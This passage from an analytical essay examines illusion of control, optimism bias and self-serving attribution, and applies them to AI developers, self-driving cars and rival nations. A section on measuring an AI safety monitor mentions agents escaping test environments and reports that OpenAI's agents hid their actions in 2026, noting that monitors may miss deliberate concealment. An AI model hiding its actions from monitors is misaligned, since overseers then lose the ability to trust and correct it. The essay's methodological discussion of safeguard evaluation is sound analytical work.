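To test this explanation, Klusowski and colleagues asked some people for their estimates before anyone had a box. In the first of two experiments, people gave the box they thought most likely to win an average chance of 39.9% before selection, 38.4% after choosing and 39.7% after random assignment. If choosing created the illusion, the estimate after choosing should have been the highest. The second experiment also showed no rise after choosing. Monson, James and colleagues repeated the test with 3,064 people in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (2024). The share who gave the boxes unequal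 chances was 20.7% before selection, 22.0% after choosing and 22.2% after random assignment. People who agreed with superstitious statements, such as that the number 13 is unlucky, were more likely to give unequal chances.

Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes very little, but they wonder whether this refutes Langer. People who play their children's birthdays in a lottery also hold their beliefs before they choose, and Langer considered choice only one of several influences. Klusowski and colleagues did not test competition, familiarity or active involvement, so those parts of her theory might still hold.

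The new experiments are much larger and better controlled than the office lottery, so they are a good reason to stop citing it as proof that choosing makes people feel in control. They don't undermine the button experiments, in which both participants and spectators misjudged a long series of successes. An engineer who trusts a safeguard she selected may have selected it because she already trusted it, perhaps with good reason. A long record without accidents is more likely to mislead her than having chosen the safeguard herself.

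### Too little confidence in real control

People can also underestimate their control. Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore reported in 2011 that people overestimate their control when they have little and tend to underestimate it when they have a lot. In a dissertation using the light task, Cobbs found the same pattern. Jenkins and Ward's summary tables contain an example as well, since a ΔP of 0.7 got a median rating of 50. (On their scale, the correct rating would have been about 70.)

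Part of the reason is that people are unsure how much control they have. When they have none, every error must be an overestimate because the scale starts at zero, and when they have almost complete control, nearly every error must be an underestimate. Most experiments on the illusion of control have used tasks of pure chance, so they could hardly have found underestimates. But the limits of the scale don't explain why a useless button got a rating of 0 when the light was rare and 72.5 when it was common.

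People's judgments of their control also seem to depend on whether they want the outcome. Alloy and Abramson found that students without depression underestimated their control over an outcome they did not want. The control heuristic would predict this, because people do not intend unwanted outcomes. If this applies to companies, a developer might overrate its influence on its system's good behaviour and overlook how its training methods contribute to bad behaviour.

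It would therefore be wrong to discount every claim of control automatically. A developer with excellent safeguards may underestimate them, and its rival may also underestimate its own. Checking whether an own-other gap is justified requires ΔP for both systems.

### Measuring an AI safeguard

Suppose a developer has a monitor that watches an AI agent and blocks forbidden actions. It runs 10,000 tasks with the monitor and 10,000 similar tasks without it. The agent breaks a rule in 50 of the monitored tasks and 200 of the others. The outcome here is a failure, so a useful safeguard has a negative ΔP:

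ΔP = 50/10,000 - 200/10,000 = 0.005 - 0.02 = -0.015

A monitor that cuts an agent's failure rate from 2% to 0.5% prevents three quarters of the failures, but the difference between the two rates, -0.015, looks tiny. Even a perfect monitor could only have reached -0.02. The developer should therefore publish both failure rates as well as the difference.

The tasks done with and without the monitor also have to be comparable. If engineers switch the monitor on only for dangerous work, it may seem to cause failures, and if they use it mainly for routine work, it will look better than it is. Assigning tasks to the two groups at random avoids this. The developer must also count the same kind of occasion in both groups. Hours when the agent is idle, like the pauses in the light experiments, would distort the comparison if they were included in only one group.

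Without such a comparison, a good record proves little. Suppose a company completes 1,000 tasks with its safeguard on and has no serious accident. If the accident rate without the safeguard would have been 1 in 10,000 tasks, the company had about a 90% chance of a clean record without it. If the rate would have been 1 in 100, a clean record without the safeguard would have been almost impossible, and the company could fairly take credit. The record's value as evidence therefore depends on a rate that the company may never have measured. Someone who assumes that disaster was otherwise certain is making the same mistake about an accident-free day that Jenkins and Ward's participants made about the light.

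Rare disasters make even a proper experiment difficult. After 10,000 tasks without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, since about 5% of such runs would have no disasters at that rate. Suppose a safeguard halves the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance, the developer would need about 470,000 tasks with the safeguard and as many without it, and should expect about 47 disasters in the unprotected group. Nobody should run that experiment if a disaster means deaths or the loss of control over a powerful system.

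Developers can instead measure failures that are more common or less harmful, such as minor rule-breaking or attempts to escape from a closed test environment. This gives a real ΔP, but for a different outcome. Applying it to disasters assumes that whatever stops the small failures will also stop the large ones. That is plausible if both come from the same sort of careless error, but much less plausible if the worst failures involve an agent hiding what it does, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. This is because a monitor that reliably catches careless errors may miss deliberate concealment.

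## How being in control lowers the risk people see

People who feel in control of a hazard tend to see less risk in it, whether or not their control is real. Only some of the studies usually cited for this measured how likely people think harm is. Others measured which risks people put up with or how much a hazard frightens them.

### Acceptance, dread and probability

In 1969, Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the risks Americans chose with the risks others imposed on them. He took deaths per hour of exposure, rather than people's stated opinions, as a sign of what society would tolerate, and weighed them against the benefits in dollars. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as hunting and skiing, than from imposed ones, such as electric power generation.

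That figure measures how much risk people accept, which can differ from how much they perceive. A skier may know that the slope is more dangerous than the power station and go anyway because she enjoys it. Starr's comparison is also more about choice than control, since an airline passenger chooses to fly but can't affect the landing. And measuring risk per hour of exposure, as he did, can create a large difference by itself. Suppose hunting kills one in 100,000 hunters a year, and electricity kills one in 100,000 people. If a hunter spends 50 hours a year in the woods and people live with electricity for all 8,760, hunting looks about 175 times as deadly per hour.

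Otway and Cohen explain in *Revealed Preferences* (1975) that researchers can look for a society's preferences about risk in recorded statistics, as Starr did, or in surveys. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses, to judge 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most of the current risks were too high. This casts doubt on Starr's approach, which required him to assume that a society finds the risks it lives with acceptable.

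The survey also covered nine characteristics of each hazard, including whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether they can control it. According to Doğan's (2006) summary of this line of research in *Illusion of Control, Optimism Bias and Their Relationship to Risk-Taking Behaviors*, the characteristics fell into two groups. The first, called dread, combines lack of control, fatal consequences, the potential for catastrophe and fear. The second covers how new, invisible or poorly understood a hazard is. Dread better predicted how risky people judged a hazard to be.

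But a high riskiness rating isn't necessarily a high estimate of probability. Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in *Rating the Risks* (1979). League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, yet their typical estimate of the deaths it would cause in an ordinary year was about 20, the lowest of all. For motor vehicles it was about 28,000. They were afraid of a disastrous year. Similarly, someone who calls a rival's AI "riskier" than their own country's may mean only that they dread it more, not that an accident is more likely.

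### Drivers and passengers

Frank McKenna (1993) used driving to test two explanations of why people expect accidents to happen to others. If people are optimistic in general, they should expect a below-average risk both as drivers and as passengers. If their optimism comes from a feeling of control, it should appear only when they drive. McKenna asked people how likely they were to be in an accident in each role. They rated their risk as below average when driving but close to average as passengers. He concluded that the illusion of control explained the result better than general optimism did.

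The experiment shows that control affects how much risk people see, but calling that effect an illusion is a stronger claim. A driver can do more to avoid a crash than a passenger can. She also knows something about her own driving but nothing about an unnamed driver's, so "about average" is a sensible rating of her risk as a passenger. Even drivers who judge their risk accurately could produce McKenna's pattern, because comparative scales can make well-informed people look optimistic.

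Control may not fully explain people's optimism about their own risk. Doğan describes a study by Peter Harris and Wendy Middleton (1994) in which participants rated their own risk lowest, followed by that of an acquaintance, a friend's friend and, highest of all, a typical student. If control were the whole explanation, their ratings of how much control each person had should have followed this order, but they did not.

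In 1997, Leilani Greening and Carla Chandler tested whether people rate their own risk too low because they don't know how common accidents are. Among their 330 participants, even those who were told the base rates gave lower risk estimates when they themselves were the agent, so not knowing the average can't fully explain the low estimates. Some of these participants may still have had good reason to rate their own risk below the average.

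Horswill and McKenna, in *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, tested how feeling in control affects what people do. They showed 96 drivers video filmed from a driver's seat and told half to imagine that they were driving and half that they were passengers. Those who imagined driving chose speeds about 10 km/h faster than the film's, and those who imagined being passengers chose speeds 6.3 km/h faster. The groups did not differ significantly on the other three measures, which were following distance, overtaking and the gaps in traffic they would pull into.

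In *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, Starkey and Charlton (2020) studied perceived risk on real roads in New Zealand. Thirteen people drove a 180 km route, ten rode along while a researcher drove, and fourteen watched video of the same roads in a laboratory. At 13 places, a tone prompted them to rate how unsafe they felt from 1 to 10. The drivers gave the lowest ratings and the observers the highest. The drivers' ratings were clearly lower than the observers', but the difference between drivers and passengers did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.075).

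The passengers and observers gave similar ratings, although the passengers were in a moving car and the observers sat in a chair. This suggests that control affected the ratings more than being on the road did. But the groups were very small, and the drivers had held their licences for about eight years longer than the passengers. The drivers were also busier. When the participants later explained their ratings, the observers made twice as many comments as either of the other groups, so perhaps people who only have to watch notice more hazards. If so, some of the apparent effect of control comes from having to drive while judging the risk.

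Doğan's own survey of 307 Turkish drivers bears somewhat on whether the confidence is excessive. These drivers too judged risks differently when they imagined driving than when they imagined being a passenger. Those with a stronger illusion of control on this measure had been in more accidents, especially "active" ones, which usually means hitting something rather than being hit. If their confidence reflected skill, we would expect them to have had fewer accidents. However, people who drive a lot may become more confident and also have more accidents because they spend more time on the road.

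### How strong the link is

Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002), in *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, combined 27 samples and confirmed that people who perceive more control over an event show more comparative optimism about it. An earlier version with 21 studies found a correlation of 0.49, which Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd call a large effect. A correlation of that size means that differences in perceived control accounted for about a quarter of the variation in optimism. The strength of the link depended on participants' nationality, whether they were students, whether they were at high risk, and how the researchers measured optimism. A figure from students may therefore not apply to engineers or ministers.

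Other studies have found the same pattern. DeJoy (1989), in *The Optimism Bias and Traffic Accident Risk Perception*, found that young drivers were most optimistic about the kinds of accidents they thought were controllable. According to Menon, Kyung and Agrawal (2009), perceived control determines whether people are optimistic or pessimistic when they compare themselves with others. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* found that people who felt they had more personal control over COVID-19 were more optimistic about it.

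*Risk perception and optimism during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* found that people were most optimistic about not infecting others, less optimistic about not catching the virus, and least optimistic about avoiding severe symptoms. This may be because people can keep their distance from others but can do little about how their immune system responds. It may also be because infecting others would be shameful, and people would rather not expect it of themselves.

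Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd found three studies that could show whether feeling in control changes people's estimates of their own risk or of other people's. In all three, people who felt less control gave higher estimates of their own risk, but estimates of other people's risk rose in only some of the samples. Feeling in control therefore seems to widen the gap between the two estimates mainly by lowering people's estimates of their own risk. If that is true of AI developers, learning more about a rival would do little to remove the part of the gap that comes from feeling in control.

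The lower risk estimates people make when they are in control may be the more accurate ones, since people seem to misjudge others' risk more than their own. In *Optimistic Bias*, William Klein would like more studies that follow people and record what happens to them, to find out whose estimates are right.

Experience can strengthen or weaken this link. In DeJoy's study, drivers were more optimistic the longer they had been driving. But people who have already suffered a misfortune are usually less optimistic about it, and Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd suggest this may be because it weakens their sense of control. Years of driving teach people to drive better, but since nothing goes wrong on most trips, they also give drivers a long series of successes to take credit for.

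The preference for control can lead people to take the larger of two risks. Klein and Ziva Kunda reported in 1994 that people preferred controllable risks to less dangerous uncontrollable ones, because they thought they were better than others at controlling the danger. Suppose a controllable hazard kills 6 people in a million on average and an uncontrollable one kills 4. Choosing the controllable one makes sense for someone whose skill puts their own risk more than a third below the average. Some people have that much skill, but the average person, by definition, doesn't.

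### Choosing a risk and controlling what follows

"Control" has so far covered two things, and a person can have one without the other. Volition is choosing whether to be exposed to a risk. Outcome control is being able to affect what happens once exposed. A parachutist has plenty of both. Someone who volunteers for a drug trial has volition but little outcome control, while a conscript driving an army lorry has outcome control but little volition.

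In 2007, Loran Nordgren, Joop van der Pligt and Frenk van Harreveld separated control over a risk's outcome from volition, which is choice over whether to be exposed to it. Outcome control lowered the risk people saw, while volition raised it. The researchers argued that harm feels worse when people could have avoided it, and that anticipating this regret makes the risk seem larger. This is compatible with Starr's finding that people tolerate risks far more when they choose them, because Starr measured acceptance rather than perceived risk. People can see a chosen risk as larger and still accept it because they want what comes with it.

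For a developer who chose to build a dangerous system, the two effects pull in opposite directions. The following figures are invented, and they assume that the effects simply add up. Suppose that a person with neither kind of control would put the chance of a serious accident at 10%, that outcome control takes off 4 percentage points and that volition adds 2:

| | Little outcome control | Much outcome control |
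|---|---|---|
| Did not choose the risk | 10% | 6% |
| Chose the risk | 12% | 8% |

The founder who decided to build the system and runs its safety programme puts its risk at 8%. An engineer whose manager assigned her to the safeguards puts it at 6%, and an investor who chose to fund the company but has no say in its engineering puts it at 12%. The founder and the engineer both put the risk of an equally safe rival system, which neither of them chose or controls, at 10%. The founder's own-other gap is therefore 2 points and the engineer's is 4.

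Now suppose the founder comes to believe the company has no choice, because somebody else would build the system anyway. That belief removes the sense of volition but leaves outcome control in place, so the founder's estimate falls from 8% to 6%, although the system hasn't changed. If this is right, developers who think they are in a race they cannot leave would see less risk in their own systems than developers who feel free to stop. Researchers could test this by asking staff how free their company is to stop and how likely an accident is.

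The prediction is uncertain for several reasons. If volition had a larger effect, the founder would rate the company's own system as more dangerous than a rival's. People may also respond differently before and after a decision. Someone still deciding can avoid regret by staying out, but someone who has already committed years to a project may find it easier to decide it is safe. The regret people feel about risking their own health also may not carry over to a company whose accidents would mostly harm others.

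Other people exposed to the risk have not chosen it, and they may object for that reason alone. A founder and a member of the public could both put the chance of an accident at 5%. The founder accepts the risk, having chosen it for its large benefits, while the member of the public objects to having it imposed. A better estimate would not settle the argument, because neither has made a mistake about the probability.

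### Demanding more from a self-driving car

Passengers in a self-driving car may have chosen the ride, but they don't control the steering. On Nordgren's account, that combination should make the risk look especially large. They may also be comparing the car with an inflated idea of how well they drive.

There is good evidence that many drivers overrate themselves. Ola Svenson (1981) asked students to compare their driving with that of others in their group, and 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes put themselves in the safer half. Only half of a group can be in its safer half, so at least 38% of the Americans were wrong. More of them could have been right by their own standards, though, if they had different ideas of what safe driving is. People also tend to rate themselves above average in other areas. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in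 Comparative Self-Evaluation*, found an average effect of 0.78 standard deviations across 291 samples.

Michael Nees (2019) asked American drivers how safely they drove and how safe a self-driving car would have to be. Most thought they were safer than average, and most wanted the car to be safer still before they would ride in it, buy one or allow it on public roads. In three studies with 4,566 participants, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) also found that people demanded very high levels of safety from self-driving cars. The researchers attributed this partly to people's belief that they drive better than average and partly to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's decisions even when it performs well.

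People who think highly of their own driving seem to demand more from a self-driving car, but this explains only part of the demand. A driver who just wanted to be as safe as before would accept a car that drove as well as she thought she did. Most of Nees's drivers wanted a car that drove better than that. The loss of control may account for the rest, or people may reasonably want a margin for faults that nobody has found yet.

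Some people who refuse to use a self-driving car are right to do so. Suppose the average driver has 10 serious crashes per 10 million miles and the car has 7. A careful driver who has 5 would increase her risk by 40% if she let the car drive. Her neighbour also believes that he has 5, but he actually has 9, so he would be safer in the car. They are equally confident and give the same answers in a survey, although only her confidence is justified.

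It is hard to distinguish a careful driver from her riskier neighbour by their own crash records. If each drives 10,000 miles a year for 20 years, the careful driver has about a 90% chance of no serious crash and her neighbour about 84%. Both will probably have a clean record and feel that it proves them right. Insurers can distinguish between such drivers more reliably because they pool data from thousands of similar drivers and use more frequent events, such as hard braking.

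A government deciding whether to allow the car needs to compare it instead with the drivers it would replace. A car with 7 crashes per 10 million miles could save many lives if it replaced drunk and exhausted drivers, but it would cause more crashes than it prevented if it replaced only drivers as careful as the woman in the example.

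## Checking whether the same accident or act is explained by the same standard

When a self-driving car crashes, its maker may blame a freak hailstorm while a rival blames the maker's haste. Both could be right, since most accidents have several causes. But the maker has a double standard if it would have blamed haste for a crash of the rival's car in the same storm.

### What remains of the actor-observer asymmetry

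The American psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed in 1972 that people tend to explain their own actions by the situation and other people's by stable traits. One reason they gave is that people know more about their own circumstances. A driver who runs a red light knows that she is rushing a child to hospital and that she normally stops, but a witness knows neither. The other reason is that people tend to see causes in whatever they are looking at, and the driver is watching the road while the witness is watching the driver.

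Neither reason involves wanting to look good, so the rule should hold for successes as well as failures. Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies found almost no effect, though textbooks had treated the rule as settled for decades. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) gives the average effect as between -0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the method of analysis. Correcting for possible publication bias brought it to zero.

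The evidence also failed to support the two proposed reasons for the asymmetry. An early experiment suggested that attention mattered, but later studies did not replicate the result. If a lack of knowledge caused the asymmetry, strangers should show it more than friends do, but Malle found it was stronger among observers who knew the actor.

Although the average was zero, the results differed between bad and good events. Actors cited circumstances more than observers did for bad events, as Jones and Nisbett had predicted, but less for good ones. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose observers cite something about the actor in 50% of their explanations of both good and bad events, while actors cite something about themselves in 35% of their explanations of bad events and 65% of their explanations of good ones. The asymmetry is then 15 percentage points for bad events and -15 for good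 ones, which average to zero.

Self-serving attribution predicts this reversal, but Jones and Nisbett's rule does not. Malle's comparison can't show by itself that actors are responsible for it, because even-handed actors and grudging observers would produce the same reversal. But there is separate evidence that people explain their own successes and failures differently. *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) combined 266 studies and found an average difference of 0.96 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a good event picked at random gets a more flattering explanation than a bad one about 75% of the time. The difference was 1.05 in American samples and 0.30 in Asian ones, for which the figure would be about 58%.

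These studies are about how people explain what happens to themselves, so they don't show that Chinese officials excuse their country's accidents less than American officials do. Someone who is modest about her own exam results may still be proud of her country. Another meta-analysis, *Self-Threat Magnifies the Self-Serving Bias*, found that the bias grows when a situation threatens people's view of themselves, as a serious accident probably does for the engineers who built the system.

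Some of the bias may be honest reasoning. A student who has worked hard expects to pass, so when she does, her work is the obvious explanation. If she fails anyway, she has some reason to look for an outside cause. An engineer who has tested a system carefully could reason the same way about a failure, and this reasoning would make more sense the better the tests were.

### Reasons, background and the word "thought"

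Malle thinks that the division between person and situation is the wrong one. For example, a ferry captain who leaves harbour in bad weather might explain that the forecast was good, while a critic might say that her company gives bonuses to punctual captains. The traditional division treats both as situational explanations. But the captain considered the forecast when she decided to sail, whereas the bonuses are part of the background and she may never have thought about them.

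Malle and colleagues therefore looked for three other differences between actors and observers. The quotations below are invented, and the effects are averages in standard deviations:

| Difference | The captain | A critic | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors give more reasons, observers more background | "The forecast was good" | "She is reckless" | 0.69 |
| Actors cite more beliefs, observers more desires | "The storm was passing" | "She wanted her bonus" | 0.40 |
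| Observers more often add a word such as "thought" | "The storm was passing" | "She thought the storm was passing" | 0.45 |

The averages come from nine studies with more than 1,300 participants and 8,000 explanations. When the researchers sorted explanations in the traditional way, by person and situation, the average effects were between -0.08 and 0.10. All nine studies came from Malle's own group, so replication by other groups would be useful.

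In one experiment, students told a story from their lives and explained their actions in it. Other students listened to the recordings and explained the same actions. The storytellers gave many more reasons, with an effect of 1.03. But listeners who were asked to make the storyteller look good gave almost as many reasons as storytellers usually did, and the effect fell to about 0.20. The request gave them a motive to imagine the storyteller's point of view, but no extra information. In two other studies, observers who knew the actor well gave no more reasons than strangers did. The recording experiment had only 14 or 15 pairs per group, but if its result holds for companies, giving a rival more information may not be enough to make it explain an accident as the owner would.

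This theory differs from the traditional one only for deliberate acts. A ferry crash is unintended, so it has causes but no reasons. Most accident reports describe both deliberate acts and unintended events, such as a decision to sail followed by an engine failure, and it helps to keep them separate.

How people explain an act is also separate from whether they think it wrong. Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008), in *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, reported a difference between actors' and observers' moral judgements, but a 2018 attempt to replicate it failed.

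### The same act by two countries

In 1965, the American psychologist Stuart Oskamp published a test of whether people judge countries by the same standard. He asked American university students about similar or identical actions by the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that they applied a double standard.

Oskamp and Hartry (1968), in *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, asked 320 first-year students to rate 50 actions that the United States and Russia had both recently taken. The students almost always rated the actions favourably when they were attributed to the United States and usually rated them unfavourably when they were attributed to Russia.

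The gap was widest for warlike and competitive actions, fairly small for conciliatory ones, and almost absent for those involving the free flow of information. The students seem to have made different assumptions about what each country's weapons were for. If they had simply liked anything American, we would expect a similar gap for every kind of action. Students who read a presentation of both sides became more neutral, mainly by thinking less well of American warlike acts.

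Eagles and Tobin (1992), in *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions*, gave some of Oskamp's items and some newer ones to American and French-Canadian students. Both groups favoured the United States over the Soviet Union, the Americans more strongly. Since the Canadians were not judging their own country, national self-regard can't explain their double standard. They may have been loyal to an ally, read much the same news as the Americans, or had sound reasons to trust the United States more. The Americans' stronger preference is better evidence of favouring one's own country, although the two groups could have differed in other ways.

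All of these participants were students, and none were Soviet. Without Soviet ratings of the same list, we can't tell how much of the gap came from real differences between the countries. If both sides had favored their own country's actions to the same degree, at least one side would have been wrong about how the countries compared, as in the example of the five developers. But if Soviet students had also favored the American actions, that would have been a good sign that the Americans were responding to a real difference.

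A gap can also come from favouring one's own side or from denigrating the other. Carnegie Endowment (2015), using surveys of the public and elites in the United States and China, found that people who thought their own country exceptional did not necessarily denigrate the other. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”* repeated a 2007 study in which people were more forgiving of a transgression by a member of their own group. The researchers did not replicate the original findings but did find some bias. Among 610 Americans sorted into arbitrary groups, people favoured their own group. Among 606 Democrats and Republicans, people were harder on the other party.

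Adding a version with no names would separate leniency towards one's own country from harshness towards a rival. Researchers could randomly assign readers to one of three versions of the same incident report, naming the owner as their own country, the rival or nobody, and ask how much the owner is to blame. If the average ratings out of 10 were 4 for their own country, 7 for the rival and 6 for the unnamed owner, leniency would account for two points of the three-point gap and harshness for one.

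### When "identical" acts differ

Two acts can fit the same description and still deserve different verdicts. A navy that patrols near a foreign coast may be protecting merchant ships or preparing an invasion. If a student thinks one country is more likely to invade, he can condemn its patrols more strongly and still apply the same standard to both. His opinion about invasions may be biased, but that would be a factual error, which can be tested with evidence about what each navy has done.

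Two airliner shootdowns show how hard it can be to decide whether acts are alike. In 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing all 269 people aboard. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing 290. The political scientist Robert Entman compared American news coverage of the two. The media mostly presented the first as murder and the second as a technical glitch, according to *MH17 Incident*, a thesis on a later shootdown.

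A New York Times editorial on the Iranian airliner called the event "horrifying" but "nonetheless an accident" and invited readers to put themselves in the captain's shoes, as The Nation's *How the US Media Demonizes Iran* recounts. This was much like the task Malle and colleagues gave to listeners who had to make a storyteller look good. The editorial also suggested that Iran might share the blame for not keeping civilian planes away from the fighting.

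Admiral William Crowe, then the top US military officer, rejected any comparison between the two shootdowns. In remarks quoted by the media critic Edward Herman, he said the American commanders had reason to think they were in danger and had fired in self-defence. His argument has some merit, because the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and nobody was attacking the Soviet pilot. But the Korean airliner had strayed into Soviet airspace, whereas the Iranian one was on a normal commercial route.

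People can usually find a difference that favours their own side, so it helps to ask whether they would accept the same excuse from the other side. The Soviet government also said it believed the Korean plane was on a spying mission. Someone who excuses the American captain because of a mistaken belief should at least ask how reasonable the Soviet belief was. If it was much less reasonable, as it may have been, judging the Soviet government more harshly is not a double standard.

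### A blind test for accident reports

The tests so far concern people who read about an act. A similar test can check the people who write the accounts, such as companies reporting on their own accidents and commenting on a rival's. It takes six steps:

1. Collect crossed accounts. For two similar accidents, get each owner's account of its own accident and of the other's. Use real accidents, because Malle's meta-analysis found that hypothetical ones tend to produce the asymmetry.

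2. List the causes that each account gives, one per line. Put the reasons for deliberate decisions in a separate list from the causes of malfunctions.

3. Remove the names of companies, products, people and countries. Change "we" to "the company", since "we" shows that an owner is writing. Somebody who will not do the coding should make these changes.

4. Write the coding rules before anyone reads the lists. A cause is internal if it lies in what the owner did, neglected or built, and circumstantial if it lies elsewhere, as with an attacker or a power cut. For AI, the rules also need to cover sentences such as "the model ignored its instructions". It is best to count these as internal, because otherwise a developer could blame its own product as if it were an outsider.

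5. Have two people code the causes independently. In their first study, Malle and colleagues trained two coders on 20 cases before the coders classified the rest separately. Afterwards, ask the coders to guess who wrote each account. If they guess much better than chance, the names were not hidden well enough. AI models could do the coding faster, but they can show the same asymmetry, so they need the same precautions.

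6. Settle any disagreements, then reveal the authors and compare the shares of internal causes.

The following companies and counts are invented. At both Alder and Birch, an AI agent deleted a customer's records. Each company published an account of both accidents, and each account lists 20 causes of the malfunction. The coders find these numbers of internal causes:

| Author | Alder's accident | Birch's accident |
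|---|---|---|
| Alder | 6 of 20 (30%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Birch | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Before settling their disagreements, the two coders gave the same answer for 72 of the 80 causes, or 90%. Each called 42 of them internal, so they would have agreed on about 50% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (0.90 - 0.50) / (1 - 0.50) = 0.80

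A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. At 0.80, their coding is reliable enough to use.

Alder gave internal causes 40 percentage points more often for Birch's accident than for its own. But Alder's own accident may really have had more to do with circumstances, so this figure alone is weak evidence. Birch's gap in the same direction was 10 points. The average of the two is:

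((70 - 30) + (60 - 50)) / 2 = 25 percentage points

A real difference between the accidents can't explain this average. If Birch was more to blame for its accident than Alder was for its own, that raises Alder's gap and lowers Birch's by the same amount. A company that tends to find internal causes doesn't distort the average either, because it does so in both of its accounts.

The average also doesn't show which company has the double standard. Finding out requires a better account to compare theirs with, such as an independent investigator's. Suppose the investigator examines both accidents, and the coders classify 11 of the investigator's 20 causes as internal for Alder's accident and 10 of 20 for Birch's. Birch's accounts are then close to the investigator's, while Alder found too few internal causes in its own accident (6 against 11) and too many in Birch's (14 against 10).

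To distinguish self-serving attribution from the asymmetry that Jones and Nisbett proposed, researchers also need both companies to explain a success. Suppose Alder then goes a year without an accident, and Alder gives internal causes for this 15 times out of 20, while Birch does so 8 times. Alder's share of internal causes rises from 30% for its failure to 75% for its success, while Birch's share when explaining Alder's results falls from 60% to 40%. Under Jones and Nisbett's asymmetry, Alder would cite circumstances more than Birch both times. These figures fit self-serving attribution by Alder and reluctance by Birch to give its rival credit.

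Two accidents are too few for a firm conclusion. A gap of 25 points would be unlikely to arise by chance if all 80 causes were independent, but they come from only four documents, and a single cautious lawyer could have shaped all 20 causes in one of them. Counting accidents instead of causes is safer. If owners cited fewer internal causes than their rivals did in nine out of ten accidents, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since ten coin tosses give nine or more heads only about 1% of the time.

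Even a large and consistent gap doesn't prove that the owners are biased. An owner has the logs and may know about a faulty chip or a hacker when its rival doesn't, which is Jones and Nisbett's first reason. The researcher can check this by giving the rival the logs and asking for a new account. If the gap disappears, it probably came from missing information. Bias becomes more likely if the gap remains, but the rival may also have its own reasons to sound harsh.

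Published accounts also show only what a company is willing to write. Its lawyers may have removed every admission of fault, even if its engineers blame themselves in private. The test would then show a double standard in what the company tells the public, but not in what its staff believe. Confidential interviews with the engineers, coded in the same way, would help to show whether they hold the same double standard.

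The count also gives every cause equal weight. An owner can admit to ten small mistakes and leave out the decision that mattered, so the coders should also mark the main cause in each account. If Alder and Birch both blamed every accident on careless customers, the gap would be zero even if the fault lay in how both companies trained their agents.

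## Whether the biases survive in governments and large organisations

Many people help decide whether a government's weapons or a company's AI systems are safe enough. Engineers test them, committees argue about them, and rivals may exploit any mistake. These checks could correct the biases psychologists find in individuals, but that depends on whether people err in the same direction. Suppose the true chance of an accident is 10%. If ten advisers misjudge it, some too high and some too low, their average will probably be close to 10%. But if all ten helped build the system and each puts the chance 5 percentage points too low, their average will also be 5 points too low, and adding more such advisers won't help.

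### The argument that bias favours hawks

In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) argue that nearly all the biases psychologists had recently discovered favour hawks, people inclined to suspicion and aggression in a conflict. If a leader hears advice from a hawk and a dove, the hawk will tend to convince her more often than the evidence warrants. Three of the biases they discuss concern control, optimism and how people explain others' conduct.

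The illusion of control leads each side in a contest to believe that the result depends mostly on its own actions. A general knows his own plan in detail and can only guess at the enemy's reply, so the plan may seem to decide the outcome. Kahneman and Renshon also cite evidence that people under stress prefer strategies that make them feel in control, even when those strategies lead to worse results, so officials' estimates of their own control are unreliable in a crisis.

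Optimism makes both sides in a conflict expect to win. If one government gives itself a 70% chance of victory and its enemy gives itself 60%, the total is 130%, so they cannot both be right, just as the five developers who each rated their own system the safest could not all be right. Both governments may then prefer fighting to a compromise that either would have accepted with a more accurate estimate.

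The third bias is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. Kahneman and Renshon describe interviews in which Middle Eastern political activists attributed their adversaries' hostile acts to character and friendly acts to circumstances. A hawk who reasons this way can claim to be right whatever the enemy does, because he takes an attack as evidence of the enemy's true nature and a concession as evidence only that the enemy had no choice. Malle's meta-analysis gives reason to doubt that people favour character explanations in general, but it also found a difference between good and bad events, and the hawk's reasoning depends on that difference.

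The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the biases favour hawks. Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* recounts the journalist Matthew Continetti's objection that doves make the same errors. Doves take an enemy's docility at face value, just as hawks do with hostility. Kahneman and Renshon themselves mention politicians in the 1930s who excused Hitler's actions as a reaction to the Treaty of Versailles when they should have blamed his character. They also accept that people can be too optimistic about peace talks.

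Another problem with Kahneman and Renshon's historical examples is that we remember them because they ended badly. In 1950, American-led forces in Korea advanced towards the Chinese border, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought it obvious that they did not threaten China. China sent in almost 800,000 troops. This illustrates misplaced confidence well, but it does not show how often such confidence leads to war. If leaders felt equally confident in 100 crises and ten led to war, a historian who studied only those ten would find confidence before every war and might conclude that it was the cause. Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge the danger of hindsight and say they cannot prove that a bias was at fault in any given decision. They offer the biases as hypotheses to check against what leaders believed at the time.

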